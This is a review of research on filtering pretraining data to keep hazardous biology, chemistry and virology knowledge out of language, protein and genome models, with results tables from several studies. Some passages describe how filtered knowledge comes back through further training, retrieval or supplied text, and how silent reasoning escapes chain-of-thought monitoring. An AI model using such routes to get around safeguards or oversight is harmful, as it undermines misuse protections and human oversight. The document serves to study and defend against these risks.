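Recent language models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning, at least when the facts are real. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested this with questions that chain together harmless trivia, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) Nobody is likely to have published the answers to such odd questions, and guessing the most common answer to each type of question would be right less than 5% of the time.

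| Model | Two facts joined | Three facts joined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. Progress wasn't steady, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Gemini's score is less certain than the others because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

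The two best models improved when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two facts from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no information about the question, so they presumably help by letting the model do more computation before it answers.

Greenblatt also tested a prediction Leo Gao made in January 2023, that models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning by 2026. Gao's test question was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

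These results are evidence against a fixed limit on which facts models can combine. They also suggest that experiments with invented facts underestimate this ability, probably because real facts appear in many contexts in the training data, so a model learns to use them in more than one way. Failure in an experiment with invented facts is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail with real ones. Success on questions about Nobel laureates and chemical elements is also weak evidence about dangerous subjects, because those questions specify which facts to combine, and someone looking for a new hazard would have to work that out first.

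For misuse, silent reasoning matters less than written reasoning, because a user who wants an answer will let the model write out its steps. Developers should therefore assume that a model can combine any two facts it has learned once something brings both up. Silent reasoning is more of a concern for oversight, because a company can monitor written steps for signs of a dangerous project but can't read an inference the model doesn't write down.

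### A little French

A filter can miss small pieces of the material itself, as well as hints about it. An accident in an early language model shows what a model can learn from such pieces.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they deliberately removed pages in other languages, and were surprised that the model could still translate a little French. They then searched the corpus and found about 10 megabytes of French, mostly fragments inside English pages. One page quoted the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and translated it as "Patented without government warranty".

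GPT-2 translated poorly. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English because it was much better at writing English than French. The best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5.

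The French text made up only 0.025% of the corpus, so a filter can remove nearly all the text on a subject and still leave enough for a model to learn some of it. Rathi and Radford (2026) infer from this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that short passages can teach a capability, which is one reason they filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

However, 10 megabytes of French is a lot of text, even if it is a small share of a corpus. It comes to roughly 1.6 million words, as much as 16 long novels, and some of the fragments came with translations. A dangerous technique that survives in only three stray paragraphs would give a model far less to learn from. The absolute amount probably matters more than the percentage, which is a problem for developers with large corpora. The same 0.025% of the 5.93 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3 would be about 1.5 billion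 tokens.

We also can't infer from the French case how much a remnant would help with a task that demands precision. Half-remembered French can still get the gist of a sentence across, but a laboratory procedure may fail if it is remembered only in part.

### Whether a capable system would rediscover everything

Some AI safety writers think that leaving knowledge out of the training data won't keep an AGI from acquiring it. They argue that a system that can reason and learn as well as a human expert would soon rediscover any missing concept. Developers couldn't prevent this by making the system worse at reasoning, because reasoning is the ability they are trying to sell.

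The argument is strong for mathematics and for much of computer security. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a good enough mathematician can prove it without having seen it. A programmer who understands how software works can find a type of flaw that no textbook describes, then run the code to check.

Inference is weaker where the missing knowledge came from experiments. GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 only because the corpus contained distances to it. Without any evidence about the city, even perfect reasoning could not have identified it. People learned many facts in biology by trial and error. A very capable system might narrow down the options, but someone would still have to test them.

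This is hard to test with an ordinary model, because apparent rediscovery may be memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations, some from the history of physics, and asked which was the true reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with disguised names, where guessing would get 50%. It still recognised relativity in disguise, because the formula revealed it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking a modern model to act as though its knowledge stopped at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events.

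*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which researchers remove a scientific result and everything that directly supports it from a model, then ask the model to derive the result again. If any of that knowledge remains, they could mistake recall for discovery.

Another option is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Such a model has real gaps in its knowledge, provided no later text got into its corpus. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cutoff, its corpus probably contains later text.

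One of these models, GPT-1900, has been given something close to a rediscovery task. It learned from 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Its makers then trained it further on physics and rewarded it for reasoning about observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on the makers' own test, and a later version did better. But the makers already knew which observations mattered and gave them to the model. People originally had to make those observations first, so the experiment skips much of the work of discovery.

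The difficulty of restoring missing knowledge is central to the case for filtering. Supporters argue that filtering is useful even if some people can eventually restore the knowledge. If doing so takes an expert months of work and a laboratory, the filter has still stopped a novice with a laptop and given those guarding against misuse time to prepare. When a model runs on a company's own servers, a long attempt to reconstruct a forbidden subject would also leave written reasoning that a monitor could catch. A developer can make reconstruction harder by removing a whole subject area instead of a few key facts, and can offer a fuller version of the model to vetted researchers.

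The quickest way around the filter is often to look up the missing facts with a search tool rather than rediscover them. A model can then use those facts from the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. Filtering is therefore more useful for knowledge that is hard to find or hard to recognise than for anything a simple search would turn up.

Developers can't monitor open-weight models, so the filter has to work without other safeguards. It protects people only until someone else releases an equally capable model without a filter.

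## Language models trained without selected knowledge

Several teams have trained language models on filtered corpora to measure how well filtering keeps knowledge out of a model. In these experiments, the researchers train at least two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the selected material, and keep the models otherwise as alike as possible. They then test both models on the removed subject and on other subjects. If the filter works well, the filtered model does poorly on the removed subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on the rest.

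Comparing models that companies have already released would be cheaper but would show much less about the effects of filtering. These models differ in size, data and training, so researchers couldn't tell why one had less knowledge of virology. Researchers also have to keep the amount of training text equal, because a model trained on less text usually does worse at everything. To do this, O'Brien and colleagues used a small part of the remaining text twice when training their filtered models, and a team at Anthropic drew its filtered corpus from a larger pool of documents.

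Training from scratch is expensive, so most of the models are too small to do much that is dangerous. The researchers therefore measure success on a proxy domain, a harmless or less harmful subject studied in place of a dangerous one.

### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of such an experiment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text (about 410 million documents), then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and question-answering. The computing contract for all the training runs cost $476,000.

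The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that the makers of the WMDP question set had selected as closely related to biological threats. After some pruning, the list had 6,178 terms. A program then searched every document in the corpus for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks.

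The remaining 8% could go on to the second stage, a classifier. This was a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate whether a text really contained the biology in question. Searching for words takes almost no computation, so doing it first limits the slower classifier to the few documents that need it. Even with both stages running throughout, the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

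The researchers mainly compared two filters. The strong filter removed every document that the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final 50 billion tokens it kept documents that the keyword search had caught if the classifier marked them as harmless. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that last part, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter, and replaced them with other documents that the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on plenty of science.

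| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, without seeing the options | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a test of 57 general subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

For the version without options, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers separately, and counted the most probable one as its choice. The model with the strong filter scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing. On multiple choice, both filtered models scored well above 25%, even though the researchers had left out questions with obvious shortcuts. Some of the biology may have remained in the training data after filtering, or the models may have been good at picking the option that looks right.

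The weak filter worked about as well as the strong one and seems not to have reduced general ability. Differences of a point or two between single training runs could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that removing millions of extra harmless documents made the model much safer.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, rather than only withholding the real material, using text written by another language model. This didn't clearly work better than filtering, and it often raised the models' test scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them on the test.

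All of these models were weak by current standards. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so the experiment shows that a filter can keep a weak model from learning a modest amount of biology.

### A 33% reduction from 33.7% to 30.8%

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they tried six ways of finding it. The method that needed the least computation searched for names from a list. Another learned which pairs of words tend to occur in harmful text. Others compared how well two models predicted a document, one of which specialized in harmful text and was expected to predict harmful documents better. The method that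 needed the most computation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to judge each document against written rules. A related method needed less because it used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples.

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it used Claude to write some. Claude's answers to WMDP questions served as harmful documents, and its answers to ordinary science questions served as harmless ones. The team scored most of the methods by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful documents and most of what it flags is harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model scored 0.94. The team chose the small model because running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much.

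Chen and colleagues also tried using both classifiers, with Sonnet checking what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, even though the combined filter should have worked better than either classifier alone. They think that real web documents may differ too much from the ones Claude wrote for the test. A high score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work as a filter, and the only way to find out is to train a model on the filtered data.

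With the small model alone as the filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction, which looks odd, since 2.9 points is less than a tenth of 33.7. But each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets 25%, and no filter can take that away. What the filter can remove is the part above 25%:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

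The filtered model's advantage over guessing was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's. This is a reasonable way to calculate the effect, but it makes a small difference sound large, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing. The figure is also imprecise, because each score has a margin of 0.4 points. At the edges of those margins, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

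By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 50% of the advantage on multiple-choice questions, and nearly all or more than all of it when the models couldn't see the options. The Anthropic filter may have removed less because it targeted weapons material and left much of the related knowledge that WMDP covers. If so, the score understates how much dangerous knowledge the model lost.

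Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, programming or prose. Mathematics results were noisy and rose or fell depending on how strict the filter was. An overly strict filter hurt chemistry and biology most.

### How small errors add up

A filter that is right 99% of the time can still make millions of mistakes. If one document in 10,000 were hazardous, a hypothetical corpus of 400 million documents, about the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used, would contain 40,000 hazardous documents. A filter that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents would remove 38,000 hazardous documents and leave 2,000. It would also remove about 4 million harmless documents, so fewer than one in 100 of the removed documents would be hazardous.

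At the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, about 1,200 tokens, the remaining 2,000 documents would contain some 1.8 million words. GPT-2 learned to translate a little from slightly less French text that had slipped into its corpus. But the documents might repeat one another or contain nothing very specific, so their number alone doesn't determine how much a model would learn from them.

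Losing 4 million harmless documents would remove only 1% of the corpus, but the losses wouldn't fall evenly. A filter for dangerous biology rarely flags a recipe or a football report. If 8 million of the documents were about biology and medicine and all the false alarms came from those, the model would lose half of its training documents on the two subjects.

A second check reduces this loss but also returns some hazardous documents to the training data. For example, a better classifier that rereads everything the first stage flagged might clear 95% of the harmless documents and 5% of the hazardous ones.

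| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 38,000 | 36,100 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| Harmless documents removed | 4 million | 200,000 |

The second stage saves 3.8 million harmless documents but lets through another 1,900 hazardous ones. Which filter is better depends on how much harm those hazardous documents could do, which these counts don't measure.

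The filters' real error rates are hard to determine. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as an example of how imprecise filters that use little compute are. The share of flagged documents that were relevant was probably even lower in the actual training data, because more than a third of the test documents were relevant, and hardly any corpus contains that much dangerous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues tried removing only documents that the classifier rated more likely relevant than not, they lost 0.94% of the web documents instead of 8.42%. This suggests that most of the 34.5 million documents the strong filter discarded were harmless.

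### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter can remove less harmless text by cutting only the hazardous passages. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They wanted a model that knew biology but not medicine. The two subjects overlap so much that this is a fair imitation of the real problem.

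Their classifier labels each token separately. It uses the words on both sides, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. To get training examples, the researchers used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health and medical information". They labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated several medical features. They also labelled neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

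They then tried two ways of hiding the medical tokens. The milder method let the model read the tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The stricter method replaced them with a blank placeholder. For comparison, the researchers removed whole documents. For any given loss of medical knowledge, hiding tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing documents did.

The study's best-known result is that the stricter method caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Rathi and Radford calculated that the model filtered with the stricter method predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

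The 7,000-fold figure is so large partly because prediction improves slowly with computation, so a moderate gap in prediction corresponds to a very large gap in computation. It doesn't mean that someone would need 7,000 times as long to teach the model medicine. The figure is probably also an extrapolation. When developers train efficiently, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size. If that holds here, the smallest model in the study used about 1/900 of the computation of the largest, and an ordinary model with 1/7,000 would be smaller than any in the study.

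The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on questions from American and Indian medical exams. When models wrote their own answers to patients' questions, those with token filtering were right roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Filtering lowered biology scores slightly and didn't noticeably change scores in other subjects.

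Random errors in the labels quickly made the filter less effective. The researchers could compensate for a poor classifier by making it remove far more text, but this reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Heavy filtering harmed larger models less, since they could learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text.

### Whether filters still work on larger models

Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models predict text on virology mostly by using general patterns of English, which a filter doesn't remove. As models grow, more of the improvement comes from learning virology, and the filtered model doesn't get that improvement.

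This is encouraging, but the trend could reverse. More capable models need fewer examples to learn something, so a very large one might learn a subject from the few documents that get past the filter, as Rathi and Radford note. The largest models in these studies are far smaller than the leading systems, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a system of that size.

### Knowledge that arrives after pretraining

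Filtering a corpus controls only what a model learns from that corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was supplied with the question. They produced 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the summary. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a short text, which is a much easier task than planning a project from many papers. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone with a search tool can read the results without a model, though the novices in the desk study gained little from searching on their own.

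Circuit breaking, which alters a trained model so that its internal processing is scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up, did stop models from using the summaries. It worked well alongside filtering, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

Further training alone can also restore missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of training on related scientific text, more than ten times as many as models with the best earlier safeguards, so filtering increases the training needed to recover the knowledge but doesn't prevent recovery. Other kinds of model may need less training, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports for protein models.

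Filtered models' ability to use supplied text is partly an advantage for a company that keeps its model private. The company could offer everyone the same model but give only trusted researchers access to a database of dual-use papers.

### Methods that keep the text

Developers can also leave the text in the corpus and try to control the knowledge another way. The oldest approach is unlearning, in which they train a finished model to forget a subject. This costs much less than training a new model, but most of the knowledge seems to remain in the model. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model that had unlearned biology regained it with about a seventh of the further training needed by a model trained on strictly filtered data.

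Shilov and colleagues propose confining the knowledge to parameters that developers can delete. They reserved a small part of a model for biology and trained the model on Wikipedia. When an article was labeled "biology", the training program adjusted only the reserved parameters. It switched those parameters off for some of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

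The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved parameters but left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted those parameters, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about 1 million tokens. With an ordinary filter, it would have learned from all 144 million. The method can handle unlabelled text because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too.

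In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering the data did, at the same level of general ability. It made training about 5% less efficient. The researchers present the results as a proof of concept because the model had only 254 million parameters and they judged it by how well it predicted text.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects by giving a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields a model with 16 possible configurations. A developer who relied on filtering would have to train a new model for each configuration. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

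Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and better when half were missing. In that case, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model did as well as an ordinary model at 60%. Neither model was close to ignorant of those subjects, although in models of this size much of the ability to predict such text is probably general command of language. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

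In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) do nearly the opposite of filtering. They argue that a model needs to know dangerous material to refuse precisely. In a further round of pretraining, they put a special marker before hazardous sentences. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker, so users should get refusals.

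This reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below random guessing because the model refused most of the questions. Its average on general subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP score to 1.9%, but the general average dropped to 47.9% because the model also refused many harmless questions.

The knowledge is still in the model, however, and the researchers say their method is only for models whose parameters stay private. Filtering the training data or deleting a module before release protects an open-weight model better, because the released parameters then contain much less of the knowledge.

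### Whether ignorance makes refusals worse

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, and their results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues. The model with the stricter token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. But the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

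The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model that has never learned medicine can apparently recognise medical words as unfamiliar, so it can refuse the whole subject by refusing everything unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues wanted a model that refuses questions about hazardous virology but answers those about harmless virology, which requires telling the two apart. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at this kind of distinction and had trouble telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

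### Whether dual-use knowledge can be separated

The most serious objection to all these methods is that harmless and dangerous knowledge overlap too much to separate. A narrow filter may leave a model with nearly all the dangerous knowledge, while a broad one may make it useless to biologists and doctors, whose work could save far more lives than the filter does.

Lee and colleagues found some direct evidence of the overlap. They mapped a model's internal states as it read hazardous questions from WMDP and ordinary questions on virology. On this map, 43% of the ordinary questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The overlap also caused problems for their own method. The model refused 30% of the ordinary virology questions when it had to answer in its own words.

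The filtering experiments show that selected knowledge can be removed with less loss to related subjects than people feared, at least at the level of a textbook. Chen and colleagues reduced scores on weapons questions without a significant loss in chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford removed nearly all measurable medical knowledge and lost only a little biology.

But these tests didn't cover the area where dangerous knowledge is hardest to separate from harmless knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their models still knew harmless biology, they left out virology and medical genetics because the questions overlapped too much with WMDP. That is reasonable for measuring damage to other subjects, but the measure can't detect a loss of virology knowledge, which a virologist would count as damage. Medicine and Lisp are also whole subjects with their own vocabularies, which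 makes them easier to find than a few hazardous techniques within a field of ordinary research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains than on narrower behaviours.

So a developer can probably remove most of a broad subject and keep related ones, but there is little evidence that anyone can remove only the dangerous part. Roland and colleagues accept that some capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

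The missing knowledge may not matter much to many users. Someone who wants help with homework or a spreadsheet loses nothing if the model knows no advanced virology, and a developer could offer a fuller version to the few people who need it. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could add the withheld material to a filtered model fairly efficiently, without training a second one from scratch. The developer would still have to decide who gets the fuller version, and someone could steal or misuse it. A developer that releases a model's parameters publicly has to give everyone the same model, including virologists who would have had good uses for what the filter removed.

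## Biological models trained without viral data

Hazardous virology is hard to remove from a language model's corpus because it looks like ordinary research. Filtering seems easier for models that learn from genetic sequences instead of prose. Public databases record which organism most sequences came from, so a developer can identify the viruses without judging what each document is about. The developers of two open-weight models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, filtered out viral sequences this way.

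### What the models learn from and predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own letter, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. They write DNA the same way, using four letters. Protein and genome models learn from huge collections of these strings, much as language models learn from text. EvolutionaryScale's paper *ESM3* describes training the company's protein model to predict hidden parts of proteins. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute built with several partners, predicts the next letter of DNA.

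A model gets better at this by learning which changes to a protein tend to survive evolution. If a mutation ruins an essential protein, the organisms that carry it tend to die out, so the ruined version rarely ends up in a database, and a well-trained model gives it a low probability. Researchers can therefore use the probabilities to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, without giving the model any laboratory results. Models can also generate new proteins. ESM3 generated one that glows green, like a protein found in jellyfish, but matches its closest known relative at only 58% of positions.

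These abilities are dual-use. Knowing which mutations a virus can survive helps people design vaccines, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Biological models are much smaller than the leading language models, and most are open-weight, so a safeguard has to be in the model itself.

### What organism labels can and can't do

Viruses have their own branch in the standard classification of organisms. A filter can use each sequence's label to remove everything on that branch, or only a smaller branch within it. Text has no comparable labels, so O'Brien and colleagues had to rely on a keyword list and a classifier.

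Developers who filter by viral label still have to decide whether to remove similar proteins that lack the label. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied such filters for the UK AI Security Institute in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026. About 435,000 proteins in their collection had a viral label. When they also removed proteins that closely resembled these, they removed 2.4 million in total, including 1.9 million that a filter based only on labels would have missed.

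A label also records where a sequence came from, not how dangerous it is. Most of the viral proteins in the collection came from viruses that don't infect people. Records of which hosts a virus infects have gaps too, and the team had to manually add a few viruses that cause human disease.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model with up to 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The researchers released the parameters, code and training data. Before training, they removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease.

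The exclusion seemed to work. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its probabilities did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. When testers tried to make it write such proteins, the results were effectively random. However, Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

The tests also didn't include a version of Evo 2 trained on the viral data for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the poor performance came from the missing data and how much came from viruses being hard to predict.

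EvolutionaryScale did make this comparison for ESM3-open, a small public version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered the keywords that describe what a protein does, so that users couldn't simply ask for something related to viruses or toxins. It then compared the model with one trained on unfiltered data with the same amount of computation.

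| Test | No filter | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on viral proteins (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations on other proteins (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the shape of viral proteins (from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the model's ranking of the mutations matched the laboratory ranking exactly, and 0 would mean no relation. Even the unfiltered model did much worse on viral proteins than on others, so some of Evo 2's failure may have had causes other than its filter.

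With the filter, the score on viral mutations fell to about what researchers get from a standard table of which amino acids tend to replace each other across all proteins. EvolutionaryScale concluded that ESM3-open had essentially no information about how these viral proteins evolve. But ESM3-open predicted their shapes nearly as well as the unfiltered model did, probably because viral proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins, so a model can learn much of what it needs from non-viral ones.

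### Five sizes of model and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models from scratch to find out how a filter's effect depends on its breadth and on the size of the model. The models used the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model, and came in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from the full collection of about 50 million proteins. The rest learned from a version with one of four groups removed. Each group after the first contains the one above it in this table.

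| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect people | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and close relatives of their proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

To save computation, the team tried only the two broadest filters on the largest model.

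The team then tested the models on three tasks, separately for viral and non-viral proteins. First, the models had to predict a hidden amino acid, as in training, but in proteins they had not seen. Second, they had to rank mutations by their effect, which the team checked against 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins and 186 on others. Third, they had to identify which distant parts of a protein chain touch once it folds. The results below compare the model trained with the filter that removed all viruses to an unfiltered model of the same size.

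| Parameters | Extra prediction penalty on viral proteins | Change in rank correlation for viral mutations | Change in precision on viral contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 bits | +0.001 | No material drop |
| 35 million | 0.03 bits | −0.002 | No material drop |
| 150 million | 0.11 bits | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.18 bits | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.25 bits | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

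An extra penalty of 0.25 bits means the model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower. On the mutation task, only the two largest models had statistically significant drops.

The filter barely changed performance on non-viral proteins. The prediction penalty changed by no more than about 0.01 bits at any model size, and the scores for mutations hardly changed. The two largest models got slightly better at predicting contacts in these proteins.

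Filtering lowered performance on viral mutations more in larger models, because unfiltered models improved more with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.20 without filtering but only 0.07 with it. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model improved by 0.23.

Larger filtered models still got better at viral proteins, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. The filtered model with 3 billion parameters ranked viral mutations better than the unfiltered model with 8 million. A growing gap between filtered and unfiltered models is good evidence that filtering limits a model's ability, but it doesn't mean that a larger filtered model is safer than a smaller one, because safety depends on how much the model can do, and the larger one can do more.

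At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the penalty on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. The narrower filters mostly affected predictions for the virus families they removed and left predictions for other families nearly intact. These results are encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on only the most hazardous viruses.

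The flat non-viral scores don't measure the loss to the people who need viral data most. A filter that weakens a model on viruses also makes it less useful for responding to outbreaks. The University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* (2026) describes research on using such models to learn about a new virus when scientists have very little data on it. EvolutionaryScale gives an example from an earlier outbreak, in which BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an older ESM model to spot worrying variants of a virus. The model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

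### One family accounts for most of the loss

These averages combine very uneven results across virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the extra penalty from removing all viruses, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the model had become worse at ranking mutations. It made up six of the 31 sets of measurements but more than half of the total drop. Without it, the average fall in correlation would have been about 0.07 instead of 0.12. Two other families, with 14 sets of measurements between them, showed almost no change.

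The unfiltered models were better at this family than at any other, which probably explains the result. A filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and ESM-2 models learn relatively little about most viruses. Other protein models do better on these viruses, so the same filter might lower their performance more. The filter might also have a larger effect on the ESM-2 models tested here if they trained for longer. They trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped.

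The average effect of filtering therefore doesn't apply to every virus family. For a family whose score hardly changed, there is little reason to think the filter helped. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

None of these tasks measures harm. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has yet worked out how a change in such scores translates into a change in biological risk.

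### How long the loss lasts

Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and was cheap even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. But at these sizes it would stop almost no one who had some technical skill and the data, most of which is public.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or the data. A filter may still be worth having, because it barely reduces a model's other abilities and stops people who would only use the model unmodified. But Evo 2 and ESM3-open are open-weight models, and the people most likely to seriously misuse one are also the most likely to modify it.

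### Ability that remained without the data

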